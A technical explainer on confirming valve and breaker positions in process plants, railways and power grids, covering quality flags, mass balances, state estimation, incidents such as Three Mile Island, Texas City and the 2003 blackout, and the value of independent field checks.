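All these comparisons assume that the feedback is current. Industrial protocols therefore let a device send information about a value along with the value. According to the DNP Users Group, a flag byte in DNP3 can show whether the source is online or has restarted, whether it has lost contact with a downstream device, whether someone has forced the value by hand, and whether the reading is over range.

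In OPC UA, a value carries a status code that marks it as good, uncertain or bad. It can also carry a source timestamp, from the device where the value originated, and a server timestamp, from the server that passed it on. IEC 61850 has a similar quality field, with a specific flag for old data. An old source timestamp does not prove that a value is stale, because a valve that has stood open for a week may have a week-old timestamp. A program also needs evidence that the link is working, such as a recent server timestamp with a good status code, or a counter in the PLC that keeps changing.

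The inlet valve in the earlier example was closed at 14:05. At 14:06 the radio link fails, and at 14:20 a worker opens the valve by hand. At 15:00 the database still lists the valve as closed. With its flag, the entry reads "closed, communications lost", so an operator knows to telephone the site, but if the software has dropped the flag, the entry reads only "closed".

The loss also disables the alarm logic. AVEVA's uncommanded-change alarm works only when the feedback quality is good or uncertain, presumably so that one failed link does not set off an alarm for every device behind it. The plant then relies on a separate alarm for the link. If an intermediate program marks every value as good, the comparison continues to use the stale "closed" feedback, which matches the target, so no alarm sounds. If the operator then notices the tank filling and orders the valve to close again, a block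 on the server could immediately match that order with the stale feedback and show success, although the order never reached the valve.

Quality flags and times can be lost at several points. Of the six DNP3 formats for the present value of a measurement such as pressure, two leave out the flag and none includes a time. All eight formats for a change in such a value include the flag, but only four include the time. The DNP Users Group says that Modbus, an older and very common protocol, had no way to time-stamp data accurately, and that some device makers left out quality flags because their own data was always online. A gateway that converts Modbus data to OPC UA therefore has no original time to pass on. If it adds the time of its own last poll, that time does not show when the instrument took the reading.

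Software drivers can lose detail too. GE Vernova's *Understanding Alarm Statuses* lists separate codes in iFIX, a SCADA package, for an open circuit, a failed device, an out-of-range value and a point that is on the polling list but has no data yet. But GE Vernova notes that, as of version 4.5, one of its drivers supports only two codes, "OK" and "communication error". The greatest loss probably comes at the last step, when someone exports the data to a spreadsheet or writes a tool that returns only the number to an AI agent. The agent then cannot tell a live reading from an hour-old one, even if the PLC marked the old one.

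Some faults never produce a flag. Many instruments send their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a reading of 3.8 indicates a fault, and a reading of zero clearly indicates a cut wire. With a plain switch, however, both "on" and "off" are valid readings, so a PLC input with a cut wire will usually report "off" with good quality. The second switch on the valve exposes the fault.

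### Railway points

Whoever receives a discrepancy alarm decides what to do next. Railways are stricter with points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. The signal in front of the points cannot change to proceed until the equipment has detected that the rails are in position and locked.

The website Railway Signalling Concepts describes a detector box that usually contains six contacts, three for each position of the points. A set of three closes only when the lock is in place, the open rail is far enough away and the closed rail is against the fixed rail within tolerance. The box measures the rails and the lock rather than the motor that drives them. Most valve circuits have no equivalent of the lock requirement, which guards against the points moving after the check, while the train is passing.

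The signal's own circuit then runs through contacts like these in series. A historical account at NZETC, a New Zealand text archive, describes such a circuit passing through contacts on the signal's lever, on the levers of all the points in the route and on the relays that detect trains. One open contact keeps the signal at stop. A lever contact shows only what the signaller ordered, so the detector at the rails must confirm that the points are in the ordered position. A cut wire, like points in the wrong position, keeps the signal at stop and the train waiting.

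Under Australian operating rules published by RailSafe, a flashing indicator means the points lack detection because they are out of position, still moving or not locked. The signaller's situation is like that of an operator looking at a valve with both switches off. If the route will not set, the signaller must try at least three times, check where practicable that nothing obstructs the points, and then tell maintenance staff and the network controller. Repeating the command is fairly safe because the signal stays at stop meanwhile. An AI agent's retries lack this protection unless an interlock holds back the next step.

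The method depends on correct wiring. At London Waterloo in 2017, a train collided with stationary wagons after uncontrolled temporary wiring had defeated the detection. The method also stops trains when the points are fine and only a contact is dirty. Railways can accept these stops because a stationary train is usually safe. A process plant can use the same principle for a step that can wait, such as starting a pump only after its valve has proved open. Blocking is a poor response where delay is dangerous, as with a cooling system. For such cases, Liptak (2009), in *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?*, proposes that the control system automatically shut the second valve in the line if the relief valve stays open after receiving the signal to close. That would save time, but a faulty position switch could cause the second valve to shut when nothing was wrong.

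### Faults that the comparison does not detect

A sensor fault goes unnoticed as long as the sensor's reading matches the last command. If the "closed" switch sticks in the on position while the valve is closed, the fault shows only after the next order to open, when the valve moves and the switch stays on. In a valve that moves every hour, the fault goes undetected for an hour at most, but in a standby valve that moves once a year, it can go undetected for a year. Even regular movement does not reveal a disc that has come off its stem, as happened at Browns Ferry, when the switch itself works.

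Feedback derived from the command is worse than no feedback, because it always agrees with the command. AVEVA's *Configuration Alarms tab* (2024) states that the uncommanded-change alarm cannot work without feedback, and the software does not let an engineer enable it on a device that has none. But the software cannot check where a feedback signal comes from. If an engineer connects the command bit to the feedback input, perhaps to test the display before the valve arrives, the block's alarms can all be enabled but none can sound. An engineer can detect this from the travel time, because a valve that takes 30 seconds to close but is reported "closed" after a tenth of a second has no real feedback. With a historian that has fine enough time resolution, an engineer could search a whole plant for such valves.

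People also switch alarms off. OPC Foundation's *Alarms* distinguishes shelved or suppressed alarms, which still function and can reach a program that subscribes to them, from disabled alarms, which the system does not process at all. A disabled alarm stays silent whether or not the feedback matches the command. The current editions of ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 no longer include disabling, though older systems may still offer it. A program that takes "no alarm" as evidence of a match should first confirm that the alarm is in service.

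An alarm helps only if operators believe it. For the relief valve at Three Mile Island, Liptak recommends a limit switch and an alarm for any conflict between the valve's status and its signal. Such an alarm could have sounded within seconds of the failure. But he also reports that high-temperature and high-pressure alarms did sound that morning, and that operators ignored them because they did not trust any of the alarms.

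## Checking a reported position against flow, pressure and other process measurements

If a valve is open while its position switch and the last command both indicate "closed", no discrepancy alarm sounds, but water can still flow through it. Because mass, energy and electric charge are conserved, a wrong valve or breaker position tends to leave a mismatch among the plant's other readings. A person or program can look for that mismatch without relying on the position switch. At Browns Ferry a single flow reading was enough, but more often the evidence comes from checking whether several readings add up.

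### A water balance on one tank

Suppose a tank has vertical sides and a cross-sectional area of 10 square metres. Its inlet and outlet pipes have flow meters, but its drain has only a valve, which the display shows as closed. Both meters read zero, yet the level falls by 0.05 metres over 10 minutes.

The change in stored water should equal the inflow minus the outflow. The residual, which is the difference between the measured change and the change this rule predicts, is

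*r* = *A*Δ*h* − (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ)Δ*t* = 10 × (−0.05) − 0 = −0.5 cubic metres,

where *A* is the area, Δ*h* the change in level, *Q* a metered flow and Δ*t* the time. Half a cubic metre in 10 minutes means that 3 cubic metres an hour are unaccounted for.

The level sensor also has errors. If the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and the two errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 millimetres. The fall of 50 millimetres is about seven standard deviations, so random error alone would almost never produce it.

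The balance reveals a discrepancy but doesn't identify its cause. The drain valve may be open, the tank may be leaking, or the outlet valve may be open with its meter stuck at zero. It's also possible that the level sensor has drifted and no water has left the tank. Distinguishing between these causes requires more evidence, such as water arriving in the drain sump.

A program that repeats the check every 10 minutes makes 144 comparisons a day. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations, normally distributed errors would cause a false alarm about every two and a half days. At four standard deviations, false alarms would be more than three months apart on average, and the alarm would still detect any loss above 1.7 cubic metres an hour. A longer window detects smaller losses, because the missing volume grows while the level error stays the same. With a one-hour window, the same alarm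 would detect losses above 0.28 cubic metres an hour.

That improvement disappears when the flow is high. If 100 cubic metres an hour pass through the tank and each meter may be off by 1%, the combined meter error is about 1.4 cubic metres an hour, and the same loss of 3 cubic metres an hour is only about two standard deviations. Waiting doesn't help much if the meter errors are constant, because a constant error accumulates just as a leak does. A balance is therefore most sensitive when little is flowing, and a slightly open valve on a high-flow pipe can go undetected indefinitely.

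Pressure and flow together can show how far a valve is open, which flow alone does not. For water, the flow through a valve is roughly *K*√Δ*p*, where Δ*p* is the pressure drop across it and *K* depends on the opening. If *K* is 100 for a fully open valve, with flow in cubic metres an hour and pressure in bar, a flow of 50 should produce a drop of 0.25 bar. A drop of 4 bar at that flow gives a *K* of 25, so the valve is well short of fully open or something is partly blocking it. With no flow, both sides of the formula are zero at any opening, so the test can't show how far the valve is open.

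Large process plants apply the same idea to many meters at once. In data reconciliation, software makes the smallest adjustments to the readings that satisfy all the balances. The method assumes that the errors are random. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) warns that a systematic error, from a drifting instrument or a faulty model, also biases the reconciled values, so a plant has to find and remove such errors first. The statistical tests for finding them need more measurements than the balances require. These tests are most developed for power grids, where breakers raise the same problem as valves do in a plant.

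### State estimation in a power grid

A grid control centre receives thousands of readings of voltage and power flow, together with the reported status of each monitored breaker and switch. State estimation combines them into one consistent picture:

1. Software called a topology processor converts the breaker and switch statuses into a map of which lines and generators are connected. This map is the topology.
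2. The software writes each reading as *zᵢ* = *hᵢ*(*x*) + *eᵢ*. Here *x* is the unknown state of the grid, meaning the size and phase angle of the voltage at every junction. The function *hᵢ* comes from circuit laws and the map, and gives what meter *i* should read in that state. The term *eᵢ* is the meter's error.
3. The software searches for the state that minimises the weighted sum of squared residuals, *J*(*x*) = Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*², where *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of meter *i*'s error. Precise meters therefore count for more.
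4. It compares the minimum of *J* with a limit. If all errors are random, independent and normally distributed, *J* follows, at least approximately, a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, for *m* readings and *n* unknowns. Its average is *m* − *n*, and a value far above that means that something other than random error is present.
5. If *J* fails the test, the software divides each residual by that residual's own standard deviation. The reading with the largest normalised residual, if it exceeds a threshold such as 3, is the prime suspect. The software removes that reading and repeats the fit.

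The difference *m* − *n* measures redundancy. When it is zero, the fit can match every reading exactly, including the wrong ones, so residuals of zero are not evidence that the readings are correct.

### Why a wrong line status is different from a bad meter

A bad meter makes one value of *z* wrong, whereas a wrong breaker status makes the software's map of the network wrong, and with it the function *h* for every meter that the breaker affects. The software then compares good readings with wrong predictions.

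For example, three identical power lines might run side by side to a town. Each line has a flow meter, and a fourth meter measures the total. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt (MW). The database lists all three lines as in service, so the model predicts equal flows in the lines and a total of three times that flow. If line 3's meter reads zero, the meter may have failed while the line is still in service, or someone may have opened the line while the database still lists it as in service.

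| | Line 3's meter has failed | Line 3 is out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Readings: lines 1, 2 and 3, then total (MW) | 31, 29, 0, 91 | 46, 44, 0, 91 |
| *J* with all four meters (95% limit 7.8) | 842 | 1,352 |
| Largest normalised residual | Line 3's meter, 29 | Line 3's meter, 32 |
| *J* after removing that meter (limit 6.0) | 2.2 | 354 |
| Next meter removed | None | The total, 19 |
| *J* after removing it (limit 3.8) | – | 2.0 |
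| Final estimate for line 3 | 30 MW | 45 MW |
| Final estimate for the total | 91 MW | 135 MW |

In the first case, the software removes the one bad meter and gets the right answer. In the second, it flags the same meter first but removes two good meters, and the resulting fit passes the test despite showing 45 MW on a dead line. The two remaining readings are not enough to reveal an error in the map. Checking the map for errors before removing the second meter avoids this problem. If the model treats line 3 as open, all four readings fit, with a *J* of 2.3.

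Control centres can automate that step. *A Convex Method of Generalized State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Node-breaker Model* (2021) describes an existing approach that runs the estimator on a set of candidate topologies and keeps the one with the smallest residual. This approach can fail when several statuses are wrong at once. Ten doubtful switches allow 1,024 topologies, so *Modelling Power Network* (2017) describes a method that first finds the junction where the readings disagree, then tries flipping only the switches connected to it.

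Another approach counts the suspicious readings. *Diagnosis of Anomaly in the Dynamic State Estimator of a Power System* (2018) attributes the anomaly to the model if more than a critical number of normalised residuals exceed their threshold. It leaves the choice of that number to engineers who know the network. The count would not distinguish the two cases in the three-line example, because three of the four residuals exceed 3 in both.

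Generalised state estimation also models the individual breakers inside a substation. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) explains that a breaker known to be open adds the constraint that the flow through it is zero, and one known to be closed adds the constraint that the voltage difference across it is zero. If a breaker's status is in doubt, the flow through it becomes another unknown to estimate from the readings. This requires more meters, since each added unknown reduces *m* − *n* by one. The paper also notes that some breakers have no monitoring, so their recorded status depends on someone entering it.

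### Wrong statuses that leave no trace

Some errors escape all these methods. *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (2018) gives the condition for this in a linear model, where *h*(*x*) = *Hx*. If the wrong status introduces an error *D* into *H*, the expected residuals are (*I* − *M*)*Dx*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *M* is the matrix that turns the readings into fitted values. If this product is zero, no residual test can detect the wrong status.

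The product is zero when *Dx* is zero, which happens when the line would carry no power in either position, so its status doesn't affect any reading. The product can also be zero when *Dx* isn't, if a different state of the grid would explain the same readings. In the three-line example, meters on lines 1 and 2 alone would leave the status of line 3 undetermined.

*Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) describes cases where measurements may not reveal the position of an individual switch. When a generator produces no power, the readings are the same whether its switch is open or closed. If two switches are in one path, with the first open and the second closed, and the data shows both as closed, the estimator may detect the break in the path but place it at the second switch. According to the paper, this error does not affect the solution,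 because the grid is connected in the same way in either case.

The grid calculation gives the same result whichever of the two switches is open, but a technician about to work on the equipment between them needs to know which one it is. Similarly, zero flow through two valves in series shows, at best, that one of them is shut. A residual test checks positions only through their effects on the process at that moment, so it can miss a wrong position for the switch of an idle generator, which will matter when someone starts the generator. The test also can't detect data that someone has falsified to fit the model.

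### The estimator on 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, lost the use of its state estimator for most of the four hours before the collapse. MISO was responsible for spotting dangers that single utilities might miss. It needed a valid estimate to run its contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one line or generator after another and lists the overloads that would follow.

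At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably high mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line in Indiana, Bloomington–Denois Creek, was out of service, but the estimator still treated it as connected because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes so he could troubleshoot, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

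At 14:02 a second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped. It belonged to a utility under a different coordinator, PJM, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's estimator either. At about 14:40, staff discovered that the estimator was not running. They restored the trigger, but the estimator failed to solve.

By 15:09 a system engineer suspected that the Stuart–Atlanta line was the problem and told the MISO operator, who mistakenly replied that the line was in service. The engineer spent about 20 more minutes trying to get a solution with the line connected. At 15:29 the operator called PJM, and they determined that the line had tripped. With the status corrected, the estimator solved. The contingency analysis followed at 15:41, and both tools were running fully automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

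The estimator worked both times as a check on recorded positions. Each mismatch came from a line that the model had in the wrong state, and in the second case the engineer identified the line before anyone confirmed it. The delay came afterwards, when a colleague's statement was trusted over the flow readings. A call to the people who ran the line settled the question in minutes, and nothing in the account rules out making that call at 15:09.

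The effect of the lost hours is harder to judge. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, the northern Ohio utility where the blackout started, and mattered only because it disabled MISO's estimator. The task force's simulations show that the grid could have withstood any of the roughly 800 contingencies tested until FirstEnergy lost its Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05. By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of customer load around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. A working estimator would therefore have given MISO roughly 40 minutes to see the danger and persuade FirstEnergy to act.

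FirstEnergy might not have listened, because its operators relied on outdated information to discount correct data from callers. Its alarm software had stopped shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room had noticed. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP telephoned about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry of this.

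### The tower that filled while its level fell

The gap between the reading and the process was far larger at the Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, BP staff restarted a distillation tower that separated a petrol ingredient into light and heavy liquids. They pumped liquid in for three hours while almost none flowed out, until the tower overflowed into a vent system that released the liquid beside a group of trailers. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

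According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The night shift had filled the tower past the top of that span. After the day shift resumed the feed at 9:51, the reading fell slowly from 97% to 78%. The control board operator thought this was normal because, in his experience, the level dropped as a tower warmed up. CSB attributes the false reading to an instrument that nobody had calibrated for the density of the hot liquid. The liquid probably covered the sensor completely, so the reading fell with the liquid's density as it heated.

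A mass balance needs only the feed rate and the tower's diameter. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or about 132 cubic metres an hour, and the tower was 3.8 metres across, with an area of 11.3 square metres. With nothing leaving, the level should rise by nearly 12 metres an hour. The table assumes a steady feed and starts from about 3.7 metres, which is the level the night shift had left minus a brief outflow at 9:40.

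| Time | Transmitter | Level implied by transmitter | Level from simple balance | Level calculated by CSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 27 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 37 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 40 m | 48 m |

The agreement at 11:16 is weaker evidence than it appears, because CSB also calculated its levels afterwards from plant data. The later gap is expected, because liquid expands as it heats and the simple balance leaves this out.

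The outflow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day when the CSB believes that little or nothing was leaving the tower. Even if the operator had accepted both that reading and the transmitter's starting level of 2.7 metres, a balance of inflow and outflow would have put the level at about 16 metres by 11:16, two hours before the explosion. A balance can therefore reveal an imbalance this large even when a meter is wrong.

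Nobody calculated the difference between the flow into the unit and the flow out. The display showed the two flows on separate screens and did not compute it. The startup procedure did not tell the operator to calculate a balance or explain how, and his training had not covered why it was important. He knew that the outlet valve was shut, but this did not surprise him because he had misunderstood an instruction about where to send the product. By 12:41 the rising liquid had compressed the gas above it and raised the pressure to 33 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed this to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, and vented the tower.

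On 24 July 1994, the control room at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, showed a valve as open when it was closed. A low-level alarm had led several valves to close, and this one failed to reopen. Several columns and vessels overfilled, according to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, by the Belgian labour ministry's chemical-risk directorate (Direction risques chimiques). *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also lists control graphics that gave no overview of the process. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* concludes that such an overview should include mass and heat balance data.

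A balance alarm is hard to design for a startup. Empty pipes, exchangers and drums have to fill, so for a while more liquid should enter than leaves, and the alarm has to account for how much the equipment holds. CSB found large swings in the tower's level in 14 of the last 19 startups of the Texas City unit. An alarm set for steady running would have sounded during many of them. An alarm that compared the level reading with the accumulated flow would have done better, because it would have checked whether the liquid was where the reading indicated.

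### Adding up several signals

At Texas City, a single balance would have been decisive. Often each signal is too weak on its own, and Bayes' theorem shows how to combine several. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the signal if the valve is open divided by its probability if the valve is closed. To combine signals, one converts the starting probability that the valve is open into odds and multiplies by each ratio in turn.

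In this invented example, a valve fails to close on 0.2% of close commands, so the prior odds that it is open after one are about 1 to 499. A flow signal appears for 95% of open valves and 1% of closed ones, a likelihood ratio of 95. A high-temperature signal downstream appears for 50% of open valves and 1% of closed ones, a ratio of 50.

The result also depends on the position indication. A light that follows the command to close, like the one at Three Mile Island, shows "closed" whether the valve is open or closed, so its ratio is 1 and it gives no evidence of the valve's position. A switch that senses the valve's actual position, and shows "closed" for every closed valve and 10% of open ones, has a ratio of 0.1.

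| Chance that the valve is open | With the command light | With the real switch |
|---|---|---|
| Before any indication | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After "closed" appears | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| After the flow signal | 16% | 2% |
| After the temperature signal | 90% | 49% |

After the flow signal alone, the valve is probably still closed in both columns. The signal is right 95% of the time for open valves, but valves fail to close so rarely that most flow signals are false. After the second signal, an operator with the command light should treat the valve as open, because the probability that it is open is 90%. With the real switch the probability is 49%, which is still ample reason to send someone to look. An operator who mistakes the command light for a switch will put the probability at 49% instead of 90%.

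Of the numbers in this example, a plant is least likely to know the 10%, the share of failures to close that the switch misses. The switch is right on 99.98% of all close orders because the valve nearly always closes, so a maintenance record would make it look almost perfect despite those misses. If it missed 1% of them instead, the final chance would be about 9% rather than 49%.

### When the signals share a fault

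Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given the valve's true position. When the valve is closed, for example, a false flow signal must not make a false temperature signal more likely. A common cause, which is a single fault that defeats several checks thought to be separate, breaks this assumption.

Suppose both instruments feed the same input card in the PLC, and half of all false flow signals come from faults in that card, which also produce a false temperature signal. When a closed valve gives a false flow signal, the temperature signal then appears about half the time, the same as for an open valve. So once the flow signal is present, the temperature signal has a ratio of about 1. With the command light included, the chance that the valve is open stays at 16% instead of rising to 90%, even though each instrument is as accurate as before.

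The shared cause can also be physical, such as a second valve leaking into the same downstream pipe. The flow and the heat are then both real, but they come from the second valve, not the one being checked.

Agreement between instruments can also give false reassurance. The tower at Texas City had a high-level switch, not connected to the transmitter, that should have sounded an alarm at 2.4 metres. It had jammed on worn and misaligned parts, and the operator took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window that would have let someone outside see the liquid, was too dirty to read. The transmitter, switch and sight glass each had a different fault and would count as independent on a wiring diagram, but CSB traced all three faults to the same neglected maintenance and testing.

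For a program that reads plant data, the most likely common cause of error is the route by which the data arrives. If an AI agent gets the valve position, flow and temperature through one gateway, it may receive three stale values when the gateway stops updating. The values will agree with one another, and a mass balance calculated from them will close, because they were all true at the same earlier moment.

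## Field checks, periodic tests and the age of a record

A worker who walks to the tank and looks at the inlet valve gets evidence that has not passed through the gateway. Most hand valves, drain plugs and local switches have no sensor, so this is often the only evidence of their state. But the written result is correct only if the worker looked at the right valve and read it properly, and it goes out of date as soon as someone moves the valve.

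### Line-ups, walkdowns and tags

A line-up sheet lists the valves, breakers and switches in a system and the position each must be in before the system starts. A worker takes the sheet into the field, reads the label on each component, writes down its actual position and initials the line. For the tank, the sheet might require an open inlet valve, a closed and locked drain valve, and an open isolation valve on the small pipe to the level sensor. If someone leaves the isolation valve shut after a calibration, trapped pressure can hold the level reading steady while the tank fills.

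To check that a hand valve with no visible stem or pointer is open, the worker turns the handwheel slightly towards closed, feels whether it moves, and turns it back. Turning it towards open would prove little, because a fully open valve and one jammed shut both resist. A valve set partway, say four turns from closed, is harder to check, because counting the turns means closing it and losing the setting.

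For such a valve, a second person usually watches while the first sets it. In this method, called concurrent verification, the second person confirms the component and the intended action before the first acts. It suits actions that are hard to undo. In independent verification, the second person later goes alone and determines the position without relying on the first person's work. Concurrent verification can prevent an error, but two people at the wrong valve may each assume the other has read the label. Independent verification is more likely to find that mistake, though only after the wrong valve has moved.

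A line-up sheet covers only the components listed on it. In a walkdown, people follow the pipes and cables with the drawings in hand, so they can also find a temporary hose or a valve missing from the drawings. At Ginna, a routine walkdown revealed the tripped valve while its light still indicated "open".

Control switches need the same attention as valves. A 2023 NRC inspection report lists an event at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in which a misaligned local/remote switch made a start-up transformer inoperable. The switch belonged to the tap changer, which adjusts the transformer's voltage. A device left in "local" generally does not respond to commands from the control room, even if it otherwise works and its displayed position is correct.

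Workers also hang tags on equipment to warn others not to operate it. A tag records a restriction, but it can stay in place after the job is over, and it doesn't physically prevent anyone from moving a valve. The lockout rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.147, states that tags can create a false sense of security.

### Testing isolation before anyone touches the equipment

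OSHA's rule applies when workers service machines that could start up or release stored energy. Workers shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, apply locks or tags, and release any stored energy, such as pressure or the tension in a spring. Then, before servicing starts, an authorised employee must verify that the isolation has worked.

To check that a pump is isolated, a worker usually clears people away, presses the start button, and returns the control to "off". If the worker meant to lock the breaker for pump A but locked the one for pump B, pump A starts and reveals the error. If the pump doesn't start, the evidence is weaker, because the pump may be isolated or an interlock, such as one triggered by a shut suction valve, may have blocked the start. In the second case, the pump could run once the interlock clears.

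Electrical work requires a more direct test. Under a separate OSHA rule, 1910.333, a qualified person must use test equipment on the circuit parts that workers will be exposed to. A "breaker open" symbol on a screen therefore isn't enough. Above 600 volts, the person must also check the instrument immediately before and after the test. Electricians call the full sequence live-dead-live:

1. Touch the tester to a source known to be live, and confirm that it responds.
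2. Test the isolated circuit, and confirm that it shows no voltage.
3. Return to the live source, and confirm that the tester still responds.

A broken tester shows no voltage on any circuit. The first and third steps rule out a broken tester as the reason for the zero reading in the second. An ordinary zero reading in a control room has no such check.

Even this result can become outdated. If stored energy could build up again to a dangerous level, for example behind a leaking valve, OSHA's lockout rule requires workers to keep verifying the isolation until the job is finished or the danger has passed.

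### The closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, while the relief valve at Three Mile Island was letting water out of the reactor's cooling system, two closed valves were blocking water to the steam generators. The emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically when the main pumps stopped, but each of the two emergency lines had one of these valves, which operators called "the twelves". The valves were supposed to stay open except during one particular test of the pumps.

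According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an operator noted 14 seconds into the accident that the emergency pumps were running. He did not notice two lights showing that the valves on the emergency water lines were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. About eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no emergency water was reaching the steam generators. An operator scanned the valve lights, saw that the valves were closed and opened them.

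The relief valve's light had misled the crew, but these lights were correct. The tag can explain only half of the failure, although retellings often give it as the full cause. The running pumps may have added to the false impression, since they showed that the emergency system had started but not that water was getting through.

Staff had closed both valves two days earlier, on 26 March, for a routine test of the pumps. That accounts for the valves being shut on the 26th but not on the 28th. The Commission could not establish the reason and considered three explanations the most likely:

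- Staff never reopened the valves after the test.
- Staff reopened them, and control-room operators closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident.
- Someone closed them by mistake after the test, from a control point outside the control room.

If staff never reopened the valves, an independent check after the test or a careful look at the panel at any shift change in the next two days would probably have found them closed. If an operator closed them during the accident, no earlier check could have helped. Under the third explanation, repeated checks would have been needed, because the valves were still open straight after the test.

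The Commission also found that the plant did not adequately check that staff did surveillance tests correctly. A completed test was therefore poor evidence that anyone had reopened the valves. The Commission judged that the eight minutes without emergency water had no significant effect on the outcome, though they added to the operators' confusion. Who first noticed the missing water remains in dispute.

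### Susquehanna and the use of lights in place of a local look

Six years later, in April 1985, NRC inspection official J. G. Partlow asked whether the Susquehanna plant's licence allowed it to use control-room lights for its routine valve checks. The licence required the plant to verify periodically that certain valves in the emergency core cooling system were in their correct positions. The plant checked the lights instead of sending someone to the valves.

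The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986), which provides guidance for inspectors, allows staff to verify a valve's position using its remote position lights in the control room, if it has them. The check is meant to find valves that someone has left in the wrong position. Under the guidance, disagreement between lights and valves is expected to be rare and is left to other tests, including those that look for obstructions in the flow path. The engineering code in force also required someone to observe each valve with a remote indicator at least once every two years to confirm that the indication was accurate.

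The NRC asked for a search of its database of plant event reports before deciding. It concluded that wrong indications were too rare to justify relying on local checks alone, but the guidance gives no count or rate.

The database could undercount wrong lights, because a plant can report one only after something reveals it, and staff who check positions by looking at the light are less likely to find the error. But relying only on field checks would also have drawbacks. Staff can scan a panel every shift, while a round of valves in radiation areas takes longer and exposes people to a dose. At Three Mile Island, the lights showed the correct positions, and the crew needed only to check the panel.

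Checking the valve locally would not have caught the detached disc at Browns Ferry either. The later rule on supplementing position lights covers that kind of failure. The 1986 guidance is most persuasive for a valve that someone may have left in the wrong position, provided a recent test has shown its position light to be accurate.

### How much a second checker adds

When checkers miss a valve, plants often require another signature on the sheet. The benefit depends on how often checkers miss errors and whether they miss the same ones.

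Estimates of how often a checker misses an error usually come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) presented it in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the NRC, and the final edition followed in 1983. Analysts usually cite that edition for a probability of about 0.1 that a checker misses an error in a routine check with a written list, and 0.2 without one. The probability falls to 0.001 when the checker's own safety depends on the state of the equipment. These are broad estimates that rest largely on expert judgement, but the last one is a reason to have the people who will do the work test the isolation themselves.

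Suppose that each checker, working alone, misses an error with probability *N* = 0.01. THERP has five levels of dependence between checks, each with a formula for the chance that the second check fails after the first has failed.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check also fails | Both fail, per 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* = 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 = 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 = 0.15 | 15 |
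| High | (1 + *N*)/2 = 0.505 | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 |

Two highly dependent checks therefore fail together about 50 times as often as two independent ones. Under high dependence, making the second checker more careful hardly helps, because (1 + *N*)/2 never falls below one half. Halving *N* for the second checker would lower the 50.5 only to 50.25. Sending that person separately, without telling them the first result, could reduce joint failures far more.

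The ratio is smaller for less reliable checkers. With the handbook's 0.1 probability of a miss in a routine check, two independent checkers both miss 100 errors in 10,000, while two highly dependent checkers both miss 550. Choosing the level of dependence also takes judgement. In a worked exercise from *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, Kelly and Boring (2009) assign moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out an emergency procedure and the operator who carries it out.

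A second check commonly loses its independence when the first person shares information that can bias the second. In health care, this is called "primed" checking, as distinct from independent double checking (Human Reliability Associates, 2024). The consultancy's research review reports that priming can lead to confirmation bias and reduce the detection of errors. A line-up sheet that already contains the first worker's "open" and initials primes the second worker, so a blank sheet is better. The consultancy also cites focus groups in which intensive-care nurses described trouble finding a second checker and growing complacent about routine checks. These problems seem likely on a plant's night shift too, though the evidence comes from hospitals.

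The formulas themselves have a weak foundation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook assigned its degrees of dependence without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The paper rewrites all five formulas as one,

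*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*,

where *P* is the chance that the second action fails after the first has failed, and *a* is the degree of dependence. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to *a* = 5%, 14.3% and 50%.

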